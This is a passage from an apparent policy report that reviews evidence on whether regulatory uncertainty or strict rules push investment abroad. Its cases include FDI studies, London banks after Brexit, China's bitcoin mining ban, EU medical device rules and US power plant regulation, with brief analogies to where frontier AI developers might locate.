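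Chinn and colleagues' result also depends on their data. Choi, Furceri and Yoon (2021), in *Policy uncertainty and foreign direct investment*, did find that a country's own uncertainty reduces the FDI it receives. They had only 16 host countries, but they knew which country each flow came from, which helped them separate conditions at the destination from those at the source. Chinn and colleagues used each country's total and excluded 33 countries, many of them tax havens, because much of the FDI recorded there is money passing through to other countries. Their broad sample makes it harder to detect a modest shift between two similar countries.

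### Comparing uncertainty with actual restrictions

Few studies estimate the effects of uncertainty and strictness in the same data. *Beyond trade barriers* (Ahir, Bettarelli and colleagues, 2026) does so for trade policy. It covers investment from 243 countries and territories into 35 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1985 and 2023. It measures strictness with an index of the trade restrictions in force, and uncertainty with a version of the World Uncertainty Index that covers only trade.

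They use a gravity model, which explains investment between two countries by features such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. They then estimate how investment changes in the year one of the indices rises and in each of the next five years. The table shows the change after a one-standard-deviation rise, as a share of the average FDI flow between two countries.

| What rises | Same year | One year later | After that |
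|---|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions | About −10% | About −15% | Fades gradually |
| Trade policy uncertainty | Almost −40% | About −50% | Still large after five years |

A standard deviation measures how much an index usually varies, not how much a firm stands to lose, so the two rises are not the same size in any useful sense. The more than threefold difference between these figures therefore does not show that uncertainty does more than three times as much harm as restrictions.

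Suppose FDI falls by 1 per cent for every $1 million that trade barriers cost a typical investor, and by the same percentage for every $1 million of spread in what they might cost. If the standard deviation in the data is $15 million for the cost and $50 million for the spread, a rise of one standard deviation in the cost will cut FDI by 15 per cent, while a rise of one standard deviation in the spread will cut it by 50 per cent. The second fall is larger only because the spread has varied more in the past.

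A fair comparison needs a common unit, such as the carbon price in the German experiment by Dolls and colleagues. Ahir and colleagues relate their rise in restrictions to a real event, Colombia's tightening of non-tariff barriers in the mid-1990s, but they don't relate their rise in uncertainty to any event. It might correspond to anything from a disputed negotiation to a trade war.

The uncertainty index also rises when new barriers become more likely. The index of restrictions can't correct for this, because it records only the barriers already in force, not those investors expect. So some of the 50 per cent is probably a response to expected strictness, as it was in China's case.

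There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. An index that counts words in country reports is noisy, and random errors in a measure usually make its estimated effect too small. The full paper, *Trade Restrictions, Trade Policy Uncertainty and FDI Flows* (2026), reports similar results from several other statistical methods, including some designed to separate causation from correlation. An earlier version also found that uncertainty had a larger effect than restrictions, although the Munk School's *A Self-Inflicted Wound* describes that effect as "more than twice" as large and the fall in investment as greatest after two years rather than one. In that version, restrictions also reduced investment more when uncertainty was high, so the two effects can't simply be added together.

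Less investment arrived, but the data don't distinguish between investment that companies postponed, cancelled or sent to another country. If companies had only delayed investing, FDI should have risen sharply later, but it was still lower five years on. Either the uncertainty lasted that long or much of the investment never came. The fall was larger in countries with fewer limits on cross-border capital flows, which Ahir and colleagues attribute partly to investors' ability to move their money quickly. This is consistent with companies diverting investment to other countries, but the study did not track where the money went.

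Uncertainty had less effect on investment between countries that were far apart politically, apparently because investors already regarded such investment as risky. This implies that uncertainty discourages investment more between allies, which may matter for AI because many of the countries where an American AI company might build are US allies.

Events in 2025 give some idea of whether an effect as large as 50 per cent is plausible. Uncertainty about trade policy rose higher than in the previous round of trade disputes. Yet UN figures in Semafor's *Global foreign investment ticks up but outlook is cloudy* (2026) show that global FDI grew that year, although it fell in the United States, where much of the uncertainty originated. Eight months after uncertainty jumped, investment in general had mostly kept to its earlier trend, according to Goldman Sachs' *Trade uncertainty has a smaller impact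 on the economy than feared*. Air Freight News reported that companies showed no general pattern of switching from foreign to domestic investment in the first half of 2025, though uncertainty seemed to deter some smaller deals and new projects.

The totals make it unwise to predict that a country with unsettled rules will lose half its foreign investment. They don't disprove the estimate, though, because FDI might have grown even faster without the uncertainty.

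### When the rules are strict but known

Economists have studied how strict regulation affects investment mostly through environmental rules. *Environmental Policy Stringency and Foreign Direct Investment*, an OECD working paper, finds that countries with laxer environmental rules attract more foreign direct investment, which economists call a pollution haven effect. But the effect is small compared with other influences, including the general quality of a country's regulation, and beyond a certain point each further tightening deters fewer investors.

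The paper measures strictness by asking managers how strict they think a country's rules are. Managers who find the rules unpredictable may well call them strict, so uncertainty could account for part of even this small effect. The importance of general regulatory quality also suggests that uncertainty matters, since good regulation usually includes predictable rules, but it also includes honest officials and low paperwork.

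Later work gives strictness more weight. Chiappini and Gerard (2025), in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments*, studied 111 countries from 2001 to 2018 and found that weaker environmental rules were consistently associated with more FDI, especially in emerging economies and where corruption was high. The difference between the home and host countries' rules also mattered, which is consistent with companies seeking lighter rules. FDI responded more to a government's formal policies than to how well it enforced them. If AI companies behave in the same way, a demanding law could deter some investment even where regulators seldom enforce it.

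Companies that already operate in several countries can respond most easily to a known cost. *The U.S.–China Trade War and the Geography of Global Production* (Schymik, 2026) examines the tariffs that the two countries imposed on each other, using data on millions of workplaces in 50 economies. Multinational companies shifted activity between their affiliates, while purely domestic firms responded much less. For other countries, the gains and losses largely cancelled out, leaving a moderate net loss. An AI developer with data centres on several continents could probably shift work in a similar way, whether the cost was known or only feared.

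### Does uncertainty harm innovation more than regulation does?

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen make the strongest general claim about uncertainty in the review that the Brookings Institution published in April 2026. They point out that studies of uncertainty regularly find harm, while studies of regulation give mixed results. This is a good reason to call the harm from uncertainty more consistent, but it doesn't show that the harm is larger, because regulation can do a lot of harm in one case and a lot of good in another.

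Some of the cited evidence also concerns a different kind of uncertainty. One study found that uncertainty about monetary policy makes it harder for companies to raise money and leaves them less willing to take risks, so they invest less in innovation. A central bank's decisions affect borrowing costs for every firm, while a safety rule for a handful of AI developers would not. The examples from medical technology are more relevant because they concern the approval of particular products.

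The evidence on regulation comes largely from the GDPR. One study of 61 countries found that profits at firms heavily exposed to the EU market fell by an average of 8 per cent and sales by 2 per cent after the law took effect. Small technology firms suffered more, while large IT service providers had no significant decline. Other research found that the law increased demand for privacy technology.

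This evidence cannot show whether uncertainty or regulation does more harm. Profits and sales do not measure innovation, and confusion about how to comply may explain part of the losses. The review compares these results with studies of uncertainty that used other measures in other industries. Ahir and colleagues support the claim better because they estimated both effects on the same investment flows, but they studied trade. Sinclair and Xie's study of newspaper articles suggests the opposite.

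The GDPR study is more informative about location. A firm's exposure to the law depended on how much it sold in the EU, so even a company based outside Europe could be heavily exposed. A firm could not have avoided the cost of the law by moving its offices abroad unless it also gave up its European customers. The same is true of the EU's AI Act.

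## What did banks and crypto companies do when their rules were unsettled?

Banks and crypto companies can move business abroad more easily than most firms, so if unsettled rules push activity into other jurisdictions, we should see it in these industries. Brexit left banks in London unsure for more than four years whether they could keep selling to customers in the EU. Most of the large firms that moved something announced the move before they knew whether they could, but they moved legal entities and assets much more readily than people.

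### How banks respond to strict rules

Banks send money towards countries that regulate them lightly, even without any special uncertainty about the rules. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied the loans, securities and other claims that banks from 26 countries held in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. On average, one country's claims on another grew by 2.9 per cent a year. Other things being equal, claims on the country with the lightest restrictions on banks' activities grew about 2.25 percentage points faster than claims on the country with the heaviest. Banks based in strict countries were also more likely to open a branch or subsidiary in a lenient one.

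That is the gap between two extremes, so a small difference in rules would have a much smaller effect. Legal protection for lenders seems to matter more. A one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' rights was associated with growth about 6 points higher. Light regulation also attracted much more money to advanced economies with strong property rights than to other countries. If AI developers behave like banks, a country with few rules and weak courts won't attract many of them.

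Houston and colleagues measured how strict the rules were using three surveys of regulators, which don't measure how predictable the rules were. They classified each loan by the bank's nationality. If an American bank's London office lends to a British bank, the loan counts as American money entering Britain, even though neither bank has moved. A home supervisor that oversees the whole banking group can still take such a loan into account.

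*Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross‐Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) examined 916 takeovers from 1995 to 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger rules than their targets. These takeovers don't necessarily weaken oversight, because they can bring a lightly regulated bank into a group with a stricter supervisor.

### What London's banks did not know

Before Brexit, a bank with a licence in one country of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) could sell its services in all the others with little further permission. This right, known as passporting, allowed many banks to serve the whole EU from London.

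The June 2016 referendum put the right in doubt without ending it. According to Bhalotia, Piton and Woods (2026), in *Trade in services under regulatory barriers*, banks soon expected to lose their passports. But they didn't know when Britain would leave or what would replace the passports. Britain gave formal notice in March 2017, postponed its exit in 2019, left on 31 January 2020 and kept the old trading rules until the end of that year. Britain and the EU agreed new terms only a week before the old ones lapsed.

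Britain might have kept its access in some form, received "equivalence" instead, or ended up with neither. Equivalence lets in firms from a country whose rules achieve similar results, but the EU can withdraw it at any time. Oliver Wyman (2016), a consultancy working for a finance industry lobby group, estimated that 4,000 British jobs would be at risk if access continued much as before and 35,000 if Britain lost it without equivalence. It added that knock-on effects could almost double the damage.

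None of these outcomes was better for London than EU membership. The referendum therefore raised both the uncertainty and the expected cost of staying in London, just as the bill in the earlier example does when its chance of passing rises from zero.

### Why banks acted before they knew

Supervisors made banks plan before the Brexit negotiations ended. In April 2017, the head of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to banks, insurers and investment firms (Woods, 2017, *Contingency planning for the UK's withdrawal from the European Union*). He told them to plan for every outcome, including an exit with no agreement, and to confirm by July that their boards or senior managers had considered the plans. The authority received 401 replies (Regulation Tomorrow, 2017).

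The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, set a deadline for action as well as planning. In *Brexit*, a notice from August 2018, it said that it had expected licence applications by the middle of that year and that late applicants couldn't count on approval in time. Banks would also need core staff and systems in the euro area from the first day after Britain left. Sabine Lautenschläger, a senior ECB supervisor, argued that banks should prepare for a hard Brexit because "no one knows how Brexit will play out", City A.M. reported in *ECB’s Sabine Lautenschlaeger urges banks to speed up Brexit relocation planning*.

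A long licensing process gives a bank that might lose access to the European market a reason to set up a subsidiary there early. Suppose the subsidiary costs 10, and a bank that waits and then loses access must pay the 10 and also forgo 40 of business while it applies for a license. Acting early costs 10 either way, while waiting costs 50 if access ends and nothing if it continues, so the bank should act early if the chance of losing access is more than one in five. Uncertainty speeds up spending in this case because the subsidiary insures the bank against that loss of business.

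Banks still delayed moves where they could. In mid-2017 they were holding off on moving large numbers of people, according to Fortune (2017). After Britain postponed its exit in 2019, the ECB found that banks had transferred far fewer activities and staff than planned. Many firms were still in "wait and see" mode three months before the old rules lapsed, according to The Irish Times' *City firms move £1.2tn and 7,500 jobs out of London*. They had applied early for licences, which were slow to obtain, but put off the more disruptive task of moving staff.

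### How much moved, and when

The accounting firm EY (2022) tracked public statements by 222 of the largest financial firms in Britain. The table shows how many had moved or planned to move staff or operations to the EU, and how many jobs they expected to transfer.

| Date | State of the negotiations | Firms | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | Talks not yet begun | – | 12,500 |
| March 2017 | Britain gives notice | 53 | 10,500 |
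| June 2018 | Terms unknown | 72 | – |
| October 2020 | Terms unknown | 94 | 7,500 |
| March 2021 | New terms in force | 95 | 7,600 |
| March 2022 | New terms in force | 97 | Just over 7,000 |

All but three of the 97 firms had announced something before they knew the terms. But the number of jobs to be moved abroad later fell by more than 40 per cent, even though Britain lost its passporting rights and got almost no equivalence in return. If firms had based their first plans on the average outcome they expected, those plans should have grown as the bad outcome became certain. More likely, they had announced worst-case plans and later found that they could serve European clients with fewer people abroad. Some may also have exaggerated to influence the negotiations.

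*Brexit & The City* (Hamre and Wright, 2021), a broader count, found a similar pattern. More than 440 firms had moved or were moving something, up from 269 in March 2019. Banks were moving over £900 billion of assets, about a tenth of the British banking system. But the study found only about 7,400 staff moves or local hires, and even the largest relocations affected no more than 10 per cent of a firm's staff.

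*After the Fracture* (White, Rovnick and O'Donnell, 2026) reports a much higher estimate from the City of London Corporation, which governs the financial district, of about 40,000 jobs moved. EY's count leaves out smaller firms and unannounced moves, and it ended in 2022, but those gaps may not explain the whole difference. Whether the forecasts were wrong depends on which figure is used. Oliver Wyman estimated that 35,000 jobs would be at risk, before knock-on effects, in its scenario of lost access, which is close to what happened to Britain. EY's total is a fifth of that, while the Corporation's is slightly above it.

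Either number is small beside the district's total employment, which is near a record. *脫歐十年金融業現轉機* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese press summary, puts the total at 676,000, more than 25 per cent above 2019, but adds that Britain has lost market share in 10 of 12 categories of international finance since 2015. A growing workforce can therefore hide diversion, because new jobs that would once have gone to London can go to Paris without anyone leaving. A single warning is also weak evidence that jobs will move. Before the referendum, JPMorgan's chief executive said the bank might move 4,000 jobs out of Britain, but White and colleagues report that it now plans a London tower for up to 12,000 employees.

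### Legal entities and bookings moved further than activity

The largest international banks had moved about €1.6 trillion in assets to the EU by the end of 2022, more than the €1.2 trillion in the 2018 plans they had first agreed with supervisors, according to Oman Observer's *ECB gives banks final post-Brexit orders*. But a bank can record an asset in Frankfurt while a trader in London manages it.

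ECB supervisors reviewed 264 trading desks at banks' new European operations and found that about 70 per cent used back-to-back booking, in which the European entity records a trade and passes the risk to an affiliate outside the euro area. In the ECB's *Post-Brexit stocktake and the way forward* (2023), supervisors identified the 56 most important desks and said banks would have to run 14 of them entirely from within the EU and the rest with much stronger local staff. Some of the activity moved to the EU only years after the bookings did, because the ECB insisted.

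Ordinary lending mostly shrank instead of moving. Bhalotia and colleagues used Bank of England data to compare banks that lost their passports with London branches of non-European banks, which had never had them. From 2021, the banks that lost passports had 40 to 50 per cent less in loans to, and deposits from, European households, companies and governments than the comparison would predict. Between the referendum and 2021, the extra fall was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that the loss of passports itself caused most of the decline, although the decline began shortly before the rules changed.

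Another comparison suggests a larger role for uncertainty. Banks that did an unusually large share of their foreign business with Europe before the referendum cut that business soon afterwards. If a bank's European share was one standard deviation higher, its lending to Europe fell by about 30 per cent more after the vote and by a further 24 per cent after 2021. But these banks may have been reacting to a loss of access that they already expected, and some would probably have moved back towards a more typical share anyway.

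Banking groups that lost their EU passporting rights because of Brexit opened more European affiliates than other groups, but these affiliates didn't lend more or take in more deposits than other groups' affiliates. The groups didn't simply move the business that London lost to their own affiliates in cities such as Paris or Dublin.

Berg, Saunders and colleagues (2021), in *Brexit and the contraction of syndicated lending*, found that large loans shared among several lenders fell by 24 per cent in Britain after the Brexit vote, compared with similar markets. British firms wanted to borrow less, largely because the economic outlook had worsened. The researchers found no evidence that London had become less attractive as a centre for cross-border lending.

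British supervisors lost some influence as assets and legal entities left, but they still oversaw the traders who stayed in London. The EU's supervisors gained direct authority over business that they had previously left largely to Britain. Banks moved business because they couldn't keep their European customers without accepting another demanding supervisor, not because they wanted lighter rules.

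Frontier AI developers don't face the same pressure today, because a company can sell a model in the EU without training it there. They might behave more like banks if a government allowed only licensed local entities to sell models and took a year or more to grant a licence. Developers would then have reason to set up those entities before the rules were final, but their researchers and training runs could stay where they were.

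### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add transactions to the currency's public ledger, and the winners earn new bitcoins. Miners need cheap electricity but no local customers, and they can ship their machines abroad.

China's 2021 crackdown on crypto mining is a case of strict regulation. The central government called for it in May, and provincial authorities ordered mines to close in the following weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from 46 per cent in April to zero in July. The American share rose from 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August, and Kazakhstan's reached 18 per cent.

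Most of that initial rise in the American share occurred because the world total shrank. If China's 46 per cent had vanished and nothing else had changed, the American share would have risen from 17 per cent to 17 / 54 = 31 per cent. Later figures are better evidence of a real shift. By January 2022, the United States had 38 per cent of the world total and China 21 per cent, so the American share of mining outside China had reached 48 per cent. Total mining power had also recovered by then, through new machines as well as relocated ones.

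China's return to about a fifth of the total suggests that many miners had never left. The Cambridge researchers inferred location from internet addresses, which miners can disguise. The ban therefore pushed some mining abroad and some underground. Kazakhstan proved an unreliable refuge because it ran short of power and cut miners off in January 2022.

Like crypto mining, AI training uses a great deal of electricity and doesn't need customers nearby. But a miner can split its machines among many small sites, while a large training run usually needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. It would therefore be much harder for an AI developer than for a miner to move within a few months, or to hide its operations.

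### Crypto companies under American and European rules

For American crypto companies, the uncertainty was about how officials would apply existing law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, argued that many crypto tokens were securities and enforced that view largely through lawsuits. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, asked the SEC for dedicated rules in 2022. The SEC sued the company in June 2023 and rejected its request that December.

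Coinbase kept its American business but opened a Bermuda-based exchange in May 2023 to sell derivatives to customers outside the United States. In February 2023, Kraken settled an SEC case by ending a service that paid American customers for locking up their tokens, but it kept offering the service abroad. The SEC could still pursue both companies over what they sold to Americans.

Developers' locations changed more, but the cause is unclear. Electric Capital, an investment firm, estimated that the American share of the world's crypto developers fell from about 38 per cent in 2015 to 19 per cent in 2024. The period began years before the SEC's main lawsuits, and the share could have fallen without any American leaving if the number of developers grew faster elsewhere.

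The EU wrote a dedicated law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which applied in full from December 2024. A licence from one member state allows a company to operate in all of them. In 2025 Coinbase obtained its licence in Luxembourg, Kraken in Ireland and the exchange OKX in Malta. As with the banks, a licence shows where a company has a legal entity, but not where its engineers work. Clear rules also made one product harder to buy in the EU. Tether, which issues the largest token designed to hold the value of a dollar, didn't seek authorisation, and several large exchanges stopped offering the token to European customers.

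American policy changed in 2025. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February, and in July the United States adopted a law on dollar-backed tokens. Kraken restored its withdrawn service in most states, and OKX opened an exchange for American customers. But the new policy was both clearer and more lenient, so the companies might have responded to either change.

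## What did drug and medical device companies do when approval rules were unclear?

Drugs and medical devices are a closer parallel to frontier AI than bank loans are, because the products are new and the rules exist to protect people from them. Unclear approval rules have slowed new devices, and demanding rules have led companies to launch elsewhere first. There is much less evidence that either kind of rule has led companies to move laboratories abroad.

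### Approval depends on where a company sells

In most rich countries, a company can't sell a new drug or a high-risk medical device until an outside body has accepted the evidence for it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on both. The EU sorts devices into four risk classes, and manufacturers of riskier devices must have an independent "notified body" check them before sale, according to a European Commission proposal to amend the system.

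Drug and device approval rules, like the EU's AI Act, apply where a company sells its products, so a device maker in Boston gains little regulatory relief by moving its laboratory to Dublin. Trials on patients are an exception, because they need permission from the country that hosts them. The company can more easily launch in a different market first, such as Europe.

### The first device of its kind

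The best-known study of unclear approval rules, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017), uses FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first device in each new product category with later ones. The first devices spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for a first device and 21 for a later one.

Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs more than 7 per cent of the total spent on bringing a new high-risk device to market. It also uses up 16 to 21 per cent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which describes an earlier version of the work.

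Stern found that technical novelty explained little of the extra time the FDA took to approve the first device of its kind. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. From 1998, some modified versions received a new product code. These took longer to approve even though the agency had known the technology for years.

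It mattered more whether companies knew what to submit and reviewers knew how to judge it. Stern (2014), an earlier version, reports that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 per cent once the FDA had published formal guidance. The reduction averaged 6.1 months across nine types of device, according to Smith School of Business, and FDAnews reports a range from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 for drug-coated stents. Guidance may not explain the whole reduction, because the FDA may publish it only after its reviewers have gained experience, and experience alone would shorten later reviews.

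Stern (2013) pointed out in an online discussion of the project that the study includes only devices the FDA eventually approved. A company that gave up because it couldn't work out what the agency wanted doesn't appear in the data, so the study could understate the harm.

Small firms were less likely to go first. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among the first followers. This fits the idea that a firm short of money can't afford an open-ended review, but ordinary regulatory costs, which weigh heavily on small firms, could also explain it. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examines cases in which the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device. Innovation increased, especially among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation.

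Stern measured the average length of the delay, not how widely it varied. Once companies know that pioneers wait seven months longer, they can plan for it. Unclear procedures therefore act partly like strict ones, and clearer guidance reduces the expected delay as well as the uncertainty. A government that published good tests for frontier models might attract developers because they expected shorter delays or because they faced less uncertainty.

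*How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* examined nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles and structures to treat disease, in the period around a 2007 FDA report on how the agency would regulate the field. It found that regulatory uncertainty caused a delay here too, slowing the step from scientific discovery to technical application, particularly for the newest research topics. Neither this study nor Stern's examined whether any company developed its products in another country because of the uncertainty.

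### Twenty drug companies in nineteen countries

Ahlering (2004), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stringency on the Foreign Direct Investment of Global Pharmaceutical Firms*, did look at where companies locate. She calculated what share of its staff each of the 20 largest drug companies employed in each of 19 rich countries in 1999, leaving out the company's home country. She then compared these shares with how long each country took to approve a drug, how many methods it used to control drug prices, how well it protected patents, and eight other features such as population and corporate tax.

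Approval times ranged from 10 months in Denmark to 54 in Portugal. They had no significant relationship with investment, which population influenced most strongly. Germany and Japan took 30 and 38 months but attracted the largest shares of foreign companies' staff after the United States, while Denmark and Ireland were among the fastest and attracted some of the smallest shares.

This is roughly to be expected when approval depends on where a product is sold. EU countries were also beginning to share a central approval procedure, which made national differences less important. The staff figures also combine researchers with factory workers and sales representatives, who have to be near their customers. A country could therefore lose a laboratory and gain a sales office without its total changing.

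Surprisingly, each additional method of price control was associated with a staff share about 20 per cent larger. When Ahlering asked executives and industry experts why, nearly all described a bargain in which companies invested in a country to get better prices from its government. One executive said that France let a company earn another 2 per cent in profit if it built a factory there and another 5 per cent if it built a research centre. Another reported that a government had cut the firm's drug prices by 5 per cent after the firm decided to close a plant.

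Ahlering's regression covers too few countries to support strong conclusions. It has 265 observations, but companies in the same country face the same national rules, so there are in effect only 19 cases for separating the influence of 11 national features. If the companies' decisions within each country were related, the published margins of error are too small.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that an extra year of approval time changes a country's staff share by between −1 and +19 per cent, which would rule out a large fall. If the true margin of error were three times as large, the range would be −18 to +44 per cent, and the price-control result could easily be chance. The study is weak evidence that slow approval does no harm to investment, and it does not measure how predictable approval was. Some interviewees did say that companies want patent protection to be stable, not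 necessarily strong.

### Britain's lost drug investments

The bargaining that Ahlering's interviewees described helps explain why drug companies cancelled or paused several projects in Britain in 2025. In January, AstraZeneca abandoned a £450 million vaccine factory near Liverpool after a dispute over government support. In September, the American company Merck cancelled a £1 billion research centre in London, and AstraZeneca paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge. Eli Lilly also put a planned laboratory site on hold.

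The main dispute was about money. Drug companies had to pay the health service a rebate of almost 23 per cent on sales of newer branded medicines in 2025, much more than they had expected, and talks to reduce it had collapsed in August. They also complained that the threshold for judging whether a drug was worth its price had barely changed in more than two decades. The US government was threatening high tariffs on imported drugs, which gave companies a reason to build in America. AstraZeneca promised in July to invest $50 billion there by 2030.

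In December 2025, Britain agreed to pay more for new medicines and to limit the rebate, and the United States agreed to exempt British drugs from the tariffs. Britain had neither tightened its drug safety rules before the cancellations nor relaxed them in the deal.

Uncertainty may still have played a part, since nobody knew what the rebate or the tariffs would be a year later, but it was uncertainty about prices and trade. These cases show that a company will cancel a research centre when it is unhappy with a government, even though this does not free it from the rule it dislikes. Merck pays the same rebate on a drug sold in Britain whether it discovered the drug in London or New Jersey. An AI company could likewise cancel a data centre to pressure a government whose rules would apply to its models anyway.

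### Europe's device rules

The EU adopted a stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017, along with a companion law for diagnostic tests, and then repeatedly changed the timetable. The device law was due to apply in May 2020, but the EU delayed it by a year during the pandemic. Certificates issued under the old rules were to expire by May 2024. In March 2023, with many devices still waiting for approval, the EU extended that deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer generally had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024.

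The extensions rewarded companies that had waited, because they could keep selling their old devices for several more years, while competitors that had already paid for new certificates gained little. Companies seem to have held back until the new deadline approached. *Conformity Assessment of Medical Devices* (2026), an overview from a notified body, reports about 13,000 applications from early 2020 to the summer of 2023, and a total of more than 26,000 a year later. The European Commission (2025) has since called the repeated extensions "only a short-term solution".

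The law made approval both harder and less predictable. Manufacturers need more clinical evidence, and certification takes 19 to 22 months on average, according to a survey by the trade association MedTech Europe (2025) cited in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026). The survey also found that many manufacturers couldn't predict what approval would cost. Notified bodies differed widely in how they assessed devices, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU moves to align Notified Bodies’ practices under the MDR and IVDR*. Manufacturers caused some of the delay by submitting incomplete applications. Three-quarters of notified bodies said that the applications they received were at most half complete.

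Azamatov and colleagues suspect that variation in approval times matters more to investors than the average time does. They call this a hypothesis because nobody has published data on the variation. Notified bodies must begin reporting their approval times in 2028.

Many device manufacturers say they now launch products outside the EU first. Medical Device Network reports that, among 138 device makers in the MedTech Europe survey, the number choosing the EU for a first launch had fallen by 33 per cent for large companies and 19 per cent for smaller ones. *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* suggests that small companies may be less able to get approval in other countries. If so, the firms that still launch in the EU first may have no alternative. McDermott, Folan and Stafylas, who published another survey of manufacturers in 2026, concluded that the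 EU was no longer the preferred market for introducing new products.

Companies unhappy with the law have more reason to answer these surveys. Research for the Commission has the same weakness. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) is based on 213 replies, down from 658 in the first round. The researchers couldn't calculate a response rate because they didn't know how many companies their invitation had reached.

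American records give some independent support. *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues, 2024) covers 230 devices that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. Companies launched 184 of them abroad first, typically about five years before FDA approval. But the number launched first in the United States rose from 2 in 2013 to 12 in 2023.

Part of that increase may reflect faster American reviews for some devices, and the sample leaves out any device that never reached the American market. Still, the increase is consistent with an earlier shift in the opposite direction. When FDA reviews slowed in the 2000s, many companies began selling abroad before they sold at home, according to a report described by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. Companies seem to launch first wherever approval is easier, and to switch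 when another market becomes easier.

The 2026 survey is about where companies first launch products, although Azamatov and colleagues describe it as evidence about where innovation happens. A company can develop a device in Munich and sell it first in Boston. The FDA Group's *New MDR/IVDR Survey Finds Europe’s MedTech Innovation Engine is Slowing*, a consultancy's newsletter, suggests that this is common. About four in ten of the manufacturers in a survey it describes no longer introduced new products in the EU, yet most still did their research there. More than half said the rules had led them to cut research, which would hurt Europe without necessarily benefiting anywhere else.

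### Genetically modified crops

The EU's approval process for genetically modified crops is unpredictable in a different way, because politicians from the member states vote on a crop after scientists assess its safety, and a favourable assessment doesn't guarantee approval. The company Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow an insect-resistant maize in the EU. Twelve years later, an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. Since 2015, individual countries have also been able to ban a crop the EU has approved.

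European farmers have grown very few of these crops. The EU had 0.1 per cent of the world's area of genetically modified crops in 2020, according to *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* (Brookes and Smyth, 2024), which argues for lighter rules. That 0.1 per cent was all maize with a single insect-resistance trait, grown only in Spain and Portugal. Farmers in the main producing countries had switched to better versions years earlier.

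In 2012, the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina but kept research sites in Berlin and Ghent. It also stopped developing genetically modified crops meant only for the European market. BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians, and said it wanted to concentrate on its main markets in the Americas.

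BASF's decision is one of the clearest cases of relocation in any of these industries, but uncertainty about safety rules was probably not the main cause. By 2012, a company could be fairly confident that Europe would remain a poor market for these crops, whatever regulators decided on a particular application. AI developers are in a different position because Europeans already buy their products in large numbers.

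### Stem cell researchers

American policy on embryonic stem cells affected research directly, so a scientist could escape it by moving abroad. These cells can develop into any tissue in the body, but obtaining them usually destroys a human embryo. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money.

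A few prominent researchers left. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell biologist in San Francisco, announced his move to Cambridge in England in July 2001, while Bush was still considering what to do. In 2006, the policy researcher Aaron Levine reported that American stem cell scientists received more job offers from abroad than biologists in less controversial fields. But job offers don't show how many scientists moved, and universities abroad would have competed for scientists in such a promising field even if American policy had been settled.

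The restrictions also moved money within the United States. In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, which gave scientists a reason to choose California over foreign countries and other states. This funding was both larger and more secure, so we can't tell from California's appeal whether scientists valued the amount or the security more.

A later court case came closer to pure uncertainty. In August 2010, after President Barack Obama had relaxed the restrictions, a federal judge unexpectedly blocked funding for embryonic stem cell research. An appeals court suspended the order within weeks and overturned it the following April. During those months, scientists didn't know whether they would keep their grants, but moving a laboratory abroad could easily have taken longer than the case.

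## What did energy companies do when rules might change?

Power companies have often had to decide whether to buy expensive equipment while a court or legislature was still deciding whether they would need it, and many waited. There is much less evidence that they built in another state or country instead, because most studies of location measure how much investment one place lost but not where it went.

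### Why power plants make a good test

A new national law affects nearly every firm in a country at once, so economists have no comparison group. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues, 2026) studies the American economy as a whole, using 146 policy events since 1985. According to Equitable Growth's *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty*, one of these events was the introduction in 2009 of the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions. The bill made climate policy less certain, but it also made strict policy more likely.

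Power plants allow a closer comparison. American pollution rules often cover some states and not others, and a state can go to court to get out of one. Two plants can therefore face the same written rule and deadline while only one owner is almost sure the rule will apply. If the two owners behave differently, the reason can't be the rule's content, but it could be the average cost they expect, because an owner with a good chance of escaping the rule expects to pay less.

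An existing coal plant can't move either, so an owner who doesn't install pollution equipment on it hasn't moved that investment to another country.

### Three states that went to court

Coal plants emit sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. In May 2005, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered plants in 28 eastern states. Plants already needed one permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide, and from 2010 they would need two. They could save permits from earlier years, so a plant that expected to fall under the rule had a reason to cut pollution straight away.

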